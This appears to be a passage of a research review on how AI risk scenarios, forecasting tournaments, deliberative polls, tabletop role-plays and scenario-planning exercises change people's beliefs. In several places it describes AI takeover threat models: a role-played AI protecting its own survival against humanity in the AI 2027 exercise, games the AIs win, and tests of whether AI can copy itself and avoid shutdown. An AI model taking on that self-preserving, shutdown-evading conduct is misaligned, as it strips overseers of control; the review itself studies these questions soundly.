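Whether fear of AI leads people to act or to turn away may depend on whether it leaves them with a question they can investigate. No experiment described here tests this directly, but it fits the two companies that Fenton-O'Creevy and Tuckett contrasted. The mining company was worried about bribes, which it could investigate, while Nokia's managers avoided thinking about their strategy. A reader of *AI 2027* who wonders whether outside inspectors could have caught the AI's sabotage also has a question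 to investigate, while one who concludes that everyone will die in 2030 whatever happens has little reason to keep thinking.

People may also need time to think and someone to question. After *The Day After*, ABC broadcast a 90-minute discussion with former cabinet members, the astronomer Carl Sagan and others. Several people in the studio audience had taken notes, and one cited a scholarly argument against a unilateral freeze before asking her question. They were probably already better informed than most viewers, but they also had an hour to listen before they spoke and experts to answer them.

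## What do long discussion and role-play add to reading?

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better forecasts, has given people months to think, compared with about an hour for ABC's studio audience. In two projects, it had people who disagreed about existential risk argue with each other and recorded how much their estimates changed.

### Months of argument

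The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together experts on threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants made forecasts alone, discussed them with people from their own group, joined mixed teams, and read another team's reasoning before revising their forecasts a last time. Prizes rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments.

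Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce a shared set of estimates, but the two groups still disagreed at the end. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

The tournament also covered nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, so participants may not have spent long enough on AI. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran another project on AI alone. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants, all experts in relevant fields, were worried about AI, and 11, mostly superforecasters, were sceptical. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

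| Median estimate | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI can do most human jobs by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes extinction or other severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The gap shrank by about five percentage points, but the concerned group's final estimate was still about 167 times the sceptics'. Many participants also said that something other than the arguments they heard during the project had changed their estimates.

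The effect of discussion time is still unknown, because nobody seems to have taken similar people and given some an hour and others two months. Newcomers at the Harvard event raised their estimates by 12 points in one evening, a larger change than two months of argument produced among the institute's participants. But the institute had recruited people because they disagreed strongly, and most of them had thought about AI risk before.

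The hours of discussion did clarify the disagreement. Both groups expected AI to become very capable and thought it could eventually do severe harm. They differed over how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced system, and how well society would respond. Someone who reads *AI 2027* and finds it absurd could be objecting to any of these points, and may not know which.

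Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants estimated that even this answer would close only about 5% of the gap.

Adversarial collaborations often clarify a disagreement without converting either side. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects described some change of belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. Several in the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did.

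The estimates are dated. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT was released, and the participants in the collaboration argued in 2023, although *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) appeared in a journal only later. Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have since been settled. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Across all the settled questions, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

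Sceptics who underestimated AI's progress could still be right about extinction. Those in the collaboration already expected AI to do most human jobs by 2100 and still thought a catastrophe very unlikely. But their underestimate weakens the part of their case that relied on slow progress, and researchers could find out how large that part was by running a new round with the same people.

### Discussion among ordinary citizens

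A deliberative poll starts with people who haven't chosen a side. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and give them briefing materials that set out competing arguments. Participants then talk in small moderated groups, agree on questions for a panel of experts with opposing views, and take the survey again. In better polls, a control group answers both surveys without joining the discussions, so that organisers can allow for changes caused by the news.

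The method improves on the Harvard event because a random sample includes people who would never attend a talk about extinction, and because the organisers give no single speaker the last word. However, it can't separate the effect of the briefing from the effect of the conversation unless some participants receive only the briefing.

Stanford researchers ran a national poll of this kind in October 2025, described in the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. It involved 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare, including what companies should owe the people affected. With only 52 people, any percentage from the Colorado group has a margin of error of up to about 14 points, so only a large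 change of opinion there would be meaningful.

In several polls, discussion has made people more favourable to AI. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes an experiment in which participants became more supportive of using AI in public decisions after learning about specific cases: where to settle refugees, whom to place on a welfare-to-work programme and when to grant parole. Because the experiment had a control group, the change is unlikely to have come from the news.

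*Deliberation and AI Optimism*, a 2025 conference paper by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, also starts from the finding that deliberative polling can increase optimism about AI. They use a poll in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to study which groups become more optimistic. Meta, which sells AI products, was a partner in that poll. Its interest is a reason to look closely at who chose the questions and wrote the briefing, though it doesn't invalidate the answers.

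The effect of deliberation on fear of AI depends on the agenda, so these results don't show that the fear generally fades when people think. People who spend a weekend on parole decisions learn what an algorithm does and how a judge could overrule it, but a weekend on AI systems that resist shutdown would teach them different facts and could easily leave them more worried. The subjects are getting closer to those of AI risk scenarios, since the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab devoted its 2026 industry forum to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. But a poll that put a takeover scenario to a random sample, with critics and defenders on the panel, would be much better evidence.

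### Playing a government, a company or an AI

In a role-play, people who might say in a discussion that governments ought to cooperate have to deal with another participant who is playing the rival government and may be lying.

Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have developed since 2019, usually has four teams representing governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies, such as OpenAI. Players develop AI over a series of turns, using cards and dice. Teams can negotiate openly and act in secret, and facilitators decide the outcomes. A full game takes four or five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios (*Seeing the future of AI*, 2025) that attempts to shorten it hadn't worked and that players in the online version tended to lose interest or answer emails.

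*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. In the games, companies generally raced each other. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority in private, and no team chose to delay deployment. Governments that thought they were losing sometimes used military force to stop the leader.

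These observations of how people played are interesting partly because players kept reaching the same outcome. But the game casts players as rivals from the start, and its designers both wrote the rules and settled disputes over actions, so a race in the game is weak evidence that there will be a race in the world. It is even weaker evidence that players learned anything. The facilitators had the impression that the game changed people's beliefs, but they had not yet surveyed players systematically.

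The AI Futures Project built a tabletop exercise around *AI 2027*. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised one version in *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*. It starts in January 2028, when an American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee. Participants play the US government, China, the company's leaders, its safety team, the press and public, and the AIs. Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. A facilitator called "Reality" plays everyone else, settles contested actions, and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain.

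Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, played the AI in the simulation he describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. A dice roll determined the AI's values, and the result was bad for the humans because his character had to protect itself whenever its survival conflicted with what was right for humanity. Readers of *AI 2027* are told about such an AI from outside, whereas Adler had to work out what it would do next, knowing that his plans were probably worse than a superintelligence's. There's no reason to doubt the change of mind he reports in his title, but he was already a specialist and chose to write about the experience, so his response may not be typical.

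What players learn may also depend heavily on which version of the role-play they take part in. One person played two versions. In the first, a competent and worried US government led an agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried country but couldn't persuade the others, and the AIs won easily. Someone who played only the first could have concluded that a treaty was feasible, while someone who played only the second could have concluded that it was hopeless. One of the people behind the exercise thought China could have been bolder, so the second result may have depended on how one participant played.

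Another player tried both the AI Futures exercise, which took more than six hours, and a different game that took an hour and a half, and thought they had perhaps learned about as much from each. They wished they could trust the simulation to respond realistically to creative strategies, but the game master had to make quick decisions. Role-play may therefore not test a scenario more severely than reading does, because even though an opponent can expose a bad plan, a tired facilitator can let one succeed.

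Other exercises had narrower aims. In the three European sessions described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, participants responded to criminals using a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable rival model with few safeguards became available for anyone to download, and governments lost much of the control they had in the first. Participants spent much of their time discussing when the attacks became a national crisis and how a government could act against a company it had publicly supported. A list of such problems can be useful to a ministry even if the exercise doesn't change anyone's beliefs.

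The Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences ran a larger game, *Age of Intelligence*, for 30 students and staff in December 2024. Five teams negotiated for three hours while an environmental activist and an investigative journalist caused them problems. In a study of the game, 28 players answered a questionnaire, and the researchers found that players' experiences involved moral values and social skills. A questionnaire is closer to measurement than a facilitator's impression, but players' descriptions of an experience can't establish that they reason better after it.

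Researchers could test what playing adds to reading at fairly low cost. They could ask players for estimates and reasons before a game, then give a second group a written account of the same game. Both groups would know the plot, so any difference between them would come from playing.

### A president with one decision

The shortest role-play, used in a pilot study, takes about a minute. A researcher recruited 42 people from the Telegram channel of LessWrong, an online forum where many users worry about AI risk. About half were first told to imagine being the US president. In the scenario, China's AI has begun rapidly improving itself, China will soon give it control of military systems, and the president's advisers unanimously recommend a military strike. Participants had to decide whether to authorise the strike, and 38% did.

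Everyone then estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation between the US and China in the next 100 years.

| Form of cooperation | No scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspection of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
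| Moving most AI research into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates were higher in the group that had read about the crisis, although the story contained deception and no cooperation. Perhaps participants thought that a crisis this bad would force governments to negotiate. The combined result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.040), and with about 21 people in each group, a few optimists could have produced much of the difference.

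The control group read nothing, so it is also unclear which part of the exercise mattered. Any text about China and AI might have had the same effect, or having to decide about a strike might have been essential. The study measured people's expectations of cooperation but didn't test whether they would cooperate. The 100-year period is also long enough for a participant to imagine the agreement coming after a war.

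### Why did the disagreement last?

There are two main explanations for why the forecasters did not converge. Deliberation may have worked, uncovering different background beliefs. Or the forecasters may have spent their hours defending the answers they arrived with, as De Neys's account of deliberation allows.

The journalist Dylan Matthews, in Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), argues that a lack of information can't explain the gap, because if it did, so much exposure to new material and opposing views would have moved people further. The groups could also summarise each other's arguments well, which is good evidence against simple ignorance but weaker evidence against stubbornness, since a lawyer can summarise the other side's case perfectly without intending to accept it.

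Background beliefs can keep people apart even if they reason faultlessly. By Bayes' theorem,

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

where the strength is how many times likelier the evidence would be if a catastrophe were coming than if it weren't. Suppose both groups accept a piece of evidence with a strength of three. The concerned group's 25% means odds of one to three, which become even odds, or 50%. The sceptics' 0.10% becomes about 0.3%. Everyone has reasoned correctly from the same evidence, and the gap has grown from about 25 percentage points to almost 50.

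*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people must reach the same probability if they start with identical beliefs and each person's estimate and rationality are common knowledge. So if the forecasters were rational and understood each other, they must have started with different beliefs. Real people rarely meet any of those conditions exactly, so the theorem has limited application to the 22 forecasters.

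The collaboration offers some direct evidence that participants had different starting points. Concerned participants also tended to expect more harm from other kinds of catastrophe, while sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and wanted strong evidence before accepting that AI would be an exception. *Why They Disagree* finds a similar source of disagreement in podcast debates, where people disagree about whether designers can determine what a complex system does or whether its behaviour emerges without anyone planning it.

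But the estimates don't fit the simplest version of this explanation. The concerned group's median fell while the sceptics' rose, and evidence that both groups interpreted the same way should have moved them in the same direction. Participants may have found different arguments persuasive, or treated the other side's opinion itself as weak evidence.

The evidence that the two groups were defending their first impressions is mostly circumstantial. Both had reputations to protect, and the institute chose them because they disagreed. The two explanations also overlap. The belief that the world usually changes slowly may be a conclusion from years of successful forecasting, or a hunch that someone formed when young and has since supported with examples.

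Looking at whose views change would help a little. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes discussions that change who agrees with whom from those that shift everyone in parallel. If the most worried person before a discussion is in the middle of the group afterwards, and a former sceptic is now among the most worried, it is hard to argue that everyone was defending a first impression. If the order from most to least worried stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret, because firm background beliefs would preserve it too.

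An experiment could separate the explanations more cleanly by controlling what people read first. Researchers would recruit people with no settled view of AI risk and randomly give half of them a takeover scenario and the other half the best objections to it. Everyone would then read the material they had missed and spend the same ten hours discussing it in mixed groups. Random assignment should make the two halves' background beliefs similar on average. If those who started with the scenario were still more worried at the end, the effect of reading order would have lasted through the discussion.

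The cruxes offer a way to test the original forecasters, who estimated in 2023 how much particular events would change their minds. By 2030, it will be clear whether some of those events have happened. Suppose a sceptic said that a finding that AI could evade shutdown would raise their estimate to 1%. If an evaluator reports that finding and the sceptic moves to about 1%, the earlier disagreement looks like an honest difference in background beliefs. If the sceptic stays at 0.12% and now says the evaluation was never a good test, the disagreement looks more like defensiveness. The same test applies to a concerned participant who said they would worry less if the evaluators found nothing.

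## Do scenario exercises improve participants' judgement?

After months of argument, most of the Forecasting Research Institute's participants still expected the same future as at the start. Scenario planning is supposed to make managers less committed to the future they had assumed by having them work through several, usually three or four. La Fontaine challenges this claim and predicts that considering extra futures can strengthen commitment to the one already assumed.

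The method owes much of its reputation to Shell, which coped well with the 1973 oil price shock. Admirers say this was because Shell's planners had already worked through a similar disruption. By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using scenarios. Pierre Wack, one of Shell's planners, argued that large, well-run companies often fail because their managers judge new situations by old assumptions.

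### Success stories and student experiments

Shell's experience is weak evidence for the method, since a strong company may have more time and money for planning. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* criticises the literature for consisting largely of such success stories. Hodgkinson and Wright add in *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team* that when nobody writes up the failures, companies may adopt the method where it doesn't suit them.

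Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues searched for experiments on scenario planning and found three, all on students (*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, 2014). In one, MBA students gave wider ranges for figures such as profit margins after using scenarios, so they had apparently become less sure. In another, psychology undergraduates became more confident in long-range forecasts, such as Chicago's murder rate.

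Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) offer a possible explanation in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*. They noticed that in earlier studies, confidence fell when people wrote the alternative scenarios themselves and rose when researchers supplied them. If that pattern holds, reading a published set of AI futures could raise people's confidence, while writing their own set could lower it.

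The third experiment was more encouraging. Meissner and Wulf (2013, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*) tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced framing bias. This is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, such as "an 80% chance of success" and "a 20% chance of failure". They also reported that scenario planning led to better decisions than traditional planning tools did, but the students had rated their own decisions.

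As late as 2017, Gong, Lempert and colleagues found little research on how scenarios and forecasts affect decision-makers (*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*). In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) call the evidence that scenario planning counters bias "mixed".

### Freight experts in three workshops

Phadnis and colleagues tested the method on people who knew about the decision, in day-long workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency in the United States. Each agency wanted advice on freight infrastructure for the next 30 years and invited company executives, planners and others who knew the subject.

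A few days before the first two workshops, the experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, keeping the mix of professions similar across groups. In the morning, each group watched a video about its scenario, discussed what it would mean for the region, and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. The experts then answered the original questions again, spent the afternoon comparing all the scenarios, and answered a third time. At the federal workshop, the researchers used the same format to ask how flexible the investments should be.

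| Measure | Before | After all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Port: average confidence (0.5 is a coin toss, 1 is certainty) | 0.811 | 0.814 |
| Federal agency: chose the least flexible strategy, building specific projects | 65% | 50% |
| Federal agency: chose the second most flexible strategy | 12% | 23% |
| Federal agency: chose the most flexible strategy, setting money aside for a type of infrastructure | 7% | 11% |

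Average confidence hardly changed, but many individual answers did. At the port, experts changed their recommendation or their confidence in 70% of the 285 judgements they made both before and after the workshop. At the state department, the figure was 55% of 343. There was no control group, so some of these changes could be ordinary inconsistency. Someone rating their confidence on a seven-level scale twice in one week may well choose different levels without having learned anything.

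After the morning session at the port, when experts changed their judgements, they tended to move in the direction their own scenario favoured. Of the changed judgements about investments that were useful in the expert's own scenario, 63% had become more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. Of those about investments that were wasteful in that scenario, 69% had become less favourable, compared with 53% of all changed judgements.

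Each expert studied a randomly assigned scenario, so the assignment gave no evidence about which future was coming. On the questionnaire, experts also judged what the agency should actually do, not what it should do if their scenario came true. They may have learned something useful in the morning, such as a new reason to build a rail line. But if they learned only what one future would need, they gave that future too much weight. The experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful, so a persuasive colleague could have influenced both the votes and the questionnaire answers.

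Experts were less likely to change the judgements they had made with the highest confidence. In both workshops, they changed about 36% of these and roughly three-quarters of the rest. Part of that gap is an artefact, because someone who is already certain can't become more certain. Phadnis and colleagues also suggest that experts may discount a scenario that conflicts with the future they expect.

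The shift towards flexibility is the best evidence that considering several futures loosens commitment to one plan, but it comes from only 27 experts, who made 351 choices in total. The experts read in the questionnaire which strategies were more flexible, and after a day spent on uncertainty they could easily have guessed that choosing those would look wise. Even so, half the choices were for the least flexible strategy. Phadnis and colleagues point out that the experts may have wanted to start building whatever the future held, because American infrastructure was in such poor condition.

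They also propose looking at both people's reasons and their confidence, since an expert could keep the same recommendation for a better reason. Bago and De Neys found that some people kept the same answer to a puzzle but gave a better reason for it.

### A game in which players had to change

Nobody will know for decades whether the freight experts' new answers were better. Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) avoided that problem in *Overcoming strategic persistence* by using a business simulation with several rounds. At some point, players could succeed only by abandoning a strategy that had worked. Some players did an exercise in which they imagined different futures for their industry.

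Players who did the exercise were more likely to switch to the winning strategy. The exercise seems to have worked by making them believe in a new strategy, not just doubt the old one. It helped less when players had been very successful before, even though a long run of success is when a company most needs reminding that conditions can change.

The game rewarded change by design, so success in it could reflect either better judgement or a greater willingness to try something new. Outside a laboratory, managers also abandon good strategies to prepare for a future that never arrives. Healey and Hodgkinson's case would be much stronger if they ran a second version in which the old strategy stayed best and players who had used scenarios mostly kept it.

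### Two futures and a worse forecast

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, also used a forecasting task with known right answers. They showed 68 business students graphs of weekly demand for six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast demand for the next week. The researchers had made every graph by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

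About a third of the students saw only the graphs, and their forecasts were wrong by 16.9 units on average. The others also read two scenarios for each product, one hopeful and one gloomy. In one pair, customers liked a phone and economic conditions were favourable, but the company was in a dispute with the supplier of a key part. The average error was 24.3 units for students who read mildly worded scenarios and 23.4 for those who read strongly worded ones. Ordinary forecasting software was wrong by 10.7.

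People reading a graph tend to give too much weight to the last point, and the two scenarios made this worse instead of cancelling out. For the steadier products, every 10 units by which the last week fell below average lowered the typical forecast by about 11 units without scenarios and about 15 with them. Goodwin and colleagues infer that students took seriously whichever scenario matched the latest change and discounted the other. On this account, a student who saw that a phone had just had a bad week would focus on the scenario with the supplier dispute and discount the one with happy customers.

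The scenarios didn't make students more cautious either. Nearly all the students greatly underestimated how much demand could vary, whether or not they had read scenarios. Yet those who had read scenarios rated them above four out of five for usefulness in forecasting. Organisers who judge a scenario exercise by its feedback forms could easily overestimate its usefulness too.

This experiment was in one respect a harsh test of scenarios, because a real supplier dispute would affect sales and the students couldn't know that the stories had nothing to do with the numbers. Scenarios with relevant information might have improved their forecasts. But the result undermines the assumption that people will weigh two opposite futures evenly just because they see both.

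The same thing could happen with AI. Someone who reads one scenario of rapid progress and one of stagnation may mainly remember the rapid progress if an impressive product launched that week, or the stagnation if technology shares had just fallen.

### Ignoring one's own worst case

People can also write a pessimistic scenario themselves and then ignore it. In the first of five experiments, Newby-Clark and colleagues asked students to describe how they would complete a piece of coursework. Those who wrote a worst-case scenario thought they would finish about 0.7 days late if it came true. They then predicted that they would actually finish 1.4 days early, almost the same prediction as students who had written a best-case scenario. On average, the students finished right at the deadline.

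Writing both kinds of scenario didn't help, whichever came first. Another experiment involved 98 students who had tax returns to complete. Some had to write a pessimistic scenario made up of events they considered highly likely, but even that made no clear difference to when they expected to finish.

Other people's scenarios had a large effect on predictions. In the last experiment, 98 different students each read one of the tax scenarios and predicted when its writer would finish. They knew that the researchers had told the writer to be optimistic or pessimistic. On average, they predicted that the writer would finish 21.6 days before the deadline after reading an optimistic scenario, and 6.4 days before it after reading a pessimistic one. Among the writers whom the researchers managed to contact, those told to be optimistic had finished 10.9 days early, and those told to be pessimistic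 13.4 days early. So the readers did pay attention to the pessimistic scenarios, but these led them to predict too late a finish, and the optimistic scenarios led them to predict too early a finish.

Newby-Clark and colleagues think the writers didn't want to believe in setbacks and felt able to overcome them, for example by borrowing a friend's computer if their own failed. In earlier studies, imagining an unwelcome result did affect people's forecasts about a presidential election and a job search, which they had less control over. This explanation isn't certain, because the writers in the tax study also knew much more about their own habits than their readers did.

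If a scenario's effect depends on how much control people have over the outcome, the same AI scenario could affect engineers and the public differently. Engineers at an AI company might write a convincing account of how their safety tests could fail and still be sure that the tests will work. A member of the public, who has no influence over the tests, might read that account and become too pessimistic.

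### Managers who saw the danger and stayed put

Hodgkinson and Wright ran a scenario exercise for a large company they call Beta Co, and it failed. They had interviewed its nine senior managers beforehand, and the managers already knew the company was in trouble. One said that if the company went on as it was, "in 10 years from now we won't be here". But the same manager said the key decision belonged to the board. Another called diversification crucial, then said the business would probably still be all right in ten years without it.

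Hodgkinson and Wright used a theory by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann to explain this. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) presents the theory as four questions that managers face in order.

| Question | If the managers' answer is no |
|---|---|
| Are the risks serious if we keep our strategy? | They carry on, under little stress |
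| Are the risks serious if we change it? | They change, under little stress |
| Is it realistic to hope for something better? | They avoid the decision by delaying, passing it to someone else or exaggerating the merits of the current strategy |
| Is there enough time to look for it? | They become severely stressed, a state called hypervigilance |

Only managers who answer "yes" or "maybe" to all four questions search carefully for information and use it. Janis and Mann call this vigilance, and it comes with moderate stress. Beta Co's managers answered "no" to the third question. They saw serious risks in both keeping and changing their strategy, couldn't find a better one, and reduced their stress by delaying, passing the decision upwards and praising the company's record.

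The exercise then made the danger harder to ignore by convincing the managers that new technology would eventually replace their main product. None of the strategies they devised worked in all the scenarios, so the company carried on as before. Wright and colleagues wrote that the exercise served to "rub salt into a wound" that the managers' avoidance had partly healed. Witte's model of fear appeals would predict a similar result.

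Wright and colleagues contrast Beta Co with ABC Co, a Scottish whisky bottler. ABC Co's managers weren't especially worried at the start and mainly wanted to bottle 25% more. During the workshops, they realised they were carrying risks for both their suppliers and their customers. One manager said that a new idea about creating value had "blown away" ten years of experience. ABC Co later managed the supply chain for its whole parent group.

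The comparison fits the theory, but it rests on two companies. The researchers knew how both exercises had ended when they interpreted the interviews. They also counted ABC Co's exercise as a success because the company changed its strategy, but didn't show that the new strategy earned more money. Beta Co may have had no good options, in which case better thinking wouldn't have saved it.

Exercises can also fail for reasons other than stress. O'Keefe and Wright studied another company that kept a fragile strategy despite strong, organised pressure to rethink it. They concluded that the chief executive's aspirations had prevailed and that critics had gone unheard. In a company like that, an exercise could improve the judgement of every participant except the chief executive, who makes the decision.

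### Do participants start to think differently?

The experiments so far have mostly measured the conclusions participants reached. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) asked participants how they usually make decisions, both before and after a series of scenario workshops. They rated statements such as "I double-check my information sources" and "I make quick decisions" from one to five.

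| Self-rated style | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rational (logical and systematic) | 3.78 | 2.71 |
| Intuitive (relies on hunches and feelings) | 2.91 | 4.02 |
| Dependent (seeks advice) | 2.85 | 3.57 |
| Avoidant (puts decisions off) | 2.36 | 1.67 |
| Spontaneous (decides on the spur of the moment) | 2.54 | 1.85 |

Participants' intuitive scores rose by 1.51 standard deviations and their rational scores fell by 1.31, far larger changes than almost any others in research on scenarios. The higher intuitive score means that participants reported relying more on their feelings. The questionnaire measures haste separately, and participants reported making fewer snap decisions, which fits a slow, emotional response better than a quick one. The results are therefore less discouraging for the hope that scenarios encourage deliberation than the intuitive and rational scores alone suggest.

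There are good reasons to treat the scores with caution. The article's title mentions four companies, but its text describes 170 participants from ten organisations, and one table puts the number of participants at 107. Bodin and colleagues also list the lack of a control group as a limitation, although they report results for 44 people who didn't take part in the workshops. They chose those people for their willingness to answer twice, not at random. The two groups also differed at the start, with a rational score of 2.97 for the comparison group and 3.78 for the workshop participants.

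The effect is also suspiciously large. The questionnaire is meant to measure habits, and few people abandon the habit of checking their sources after two or three workshops. Participants may well have learned what a good scenario planner is supposed to say. Bodin and colleagues had predicted all five changes, and they acknowledge that participants may have given answers that seemed desirable.

In *Exploring Individual Differences in Scenario Planning Workshops*, Franco, Meadows and Armstrong (2013) consider how participants' thinking style might affect a workshop. They use the Myers-Briggs test, in which "sensing" people attend to specific facts and "intuitive" people to broad patterns and possibilities. Intuition in this sense is different from quick judgement. They expect sensing people to find imagining the distant future frustrating, and groups of intuitive people to be more committed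 to the exercise and more satisfied with it.

Franco and colleagues present no data to test these proposals. They acknowledge that evidence on the structure of the Myers-Briggs test is mixed, and that its results are less reliable when it sorts people into types than when it scores them on a scale. They also expect sensing people to add detail and precision, which suggests a drawback to choosing only people who enjoy the work. In a workshop on an AI takeover, for example, a participant who keeps asking which computers the system is running on may be annoying but could also find a flaw in the scenario.

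### How much of this applies to AI?

Several of these experiments used tasks with right answers, such as a true level of demand or a winning strategy, but judgements about an AI takeover have no such answers.

Comparing old scenarios with later events provides only some of the missing feedback. Abdelwahed and colleagues built a program that generates scenarios and gave it data on six countries up to January 2021. Its scenarios included all three wars that broke out among those countries over the next five years. But the scenarios put five of the 15 possible pairs of countries at war, and the researchers designed the program after the wars had started, so the match doesn't show that the scenarios would have helped anyone expect those wars.

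The freight experts also knew how ports and railways had coped with earlier changes, so they could still draw on relevant knowledge when considering an unfamiliar future. People discussing AI systems more capable than humans have less experience with which to correct a scenario, so whichever one they are given might influence them even more.

The findings about bias probably apply to AI better than the findings about benefits do. Giving extra weight to recent news and expecting one's own project to go well aren't specific to phones or coursework, and a lack of feedback would make both errors harder to correct. The benefits depend more on the situation. Flexibility is valuable when an agency can set money aside and choose a project later, but a company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, and a government that waits for more evidence may lose the chance to act.

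Past success and the lack of a good alternative could both make scenario exercises less useful at an AI company. If the company has prospered for years by building more capable systems, its managers resemble the players whom Healey and Hodgkinson's exercise helped least. If they also believe that racing ahead is dangerous but that slowing down would only give the lead to a less careful rival, they are in the same position as Beta Co's managers. Janis and Mann's theory predicts that they would respond to another frightening scenario by saying that governments should decide, that the danger is still some years off, or that their company is safer than its competitors. Each of these statements could be true, so an observer would have to find out whether the managers had looked for evidence against it.

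## How should a scenario exercise on AI be designed?

Beta Co's managers already knew their company was in danger. They needed a strategy, but their scenario exercise mostly gave them more evidence of the danger. People who organise AI exercises can avoid this mismatch by first deciding what the exercise is for, because a design that gets attention may be poor at estimating a risk, testing a policy or preparing for a crisis.

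### Four purposes

| Purpose | Suitable design | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Raise attention | One vivid story with characters | Whether people look for more information weeks later |
| Estimate a risk | Private estimates, several routes to the outcome, objections | Estimates, reasons, and whether the numbers are consistent |
| Test a policy | Several futures, with the policy added to each | Where the policy helps, fails or does harm |
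| Rehearse a crisis | Assigned roles, incomplete information, a time limit | Decisions, delays and missing powers |

These pairings are inferred from what each format makes people do. No experiment seems to have compared them.

*Europe 2031* (Juijn, Petropoulos and colleagues, 2026) is an example of the first purpose. It follows a European Commission official who can't get her bosses to take AI seriously. Juijn and colleagues chose a novella so that readers would "feel it in [their] bones". Daan Juijn said the aim was to "wake up the European continent" (Science|Business, *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, 2026).

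The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for testing policy. They leave out anything the UK government might do, so that a department can add its own policy and ask what would change. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar idea. A language model rewrites a short story about an AI harm as if a policy were in force, and a model trained to match the public's ratings scores how severe and widespread the harm is in each version. The researchers stress that the scores measure perceived harm. A useless policy could score well just because it succeeds in the rewritten story.

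Crisis rehearsals put more emphasis on who does what. In RAND's European sessions, 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played Cabinet members. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation that began with a briefing on AI risks and then gave participants ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. The American cybersecurity agency CISA planned to put the lessons from two exercises into a playbook for AI security incidents (*Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*). AI companies have also been preparing, including for a public revolt, according to Curi's *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026).

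A scenario exercise may make a rogue AI easier to imagine, but it is poor evidence of how likely one is, since the crisis happens only because the organisers included it.

### Asking for plausible or surprising futures

Many organisations build their scenarios with intuitive logics, a method that has eight stages. Participants agree on a question, such as whether people will still control AI in 2040, and list the forces that could affect the answer. They group related forces into diagrams of cause and effect, each ending in one outcome, such as how much AI research is automated. For each outcome, they describe the two most extreme results that are still plausible. They then choose the two outcomes that matter most and are most uncertain, and combine their extremes in a grid of four boxes. Finally, they note what the world is like in each box and write a story about how it got that way.

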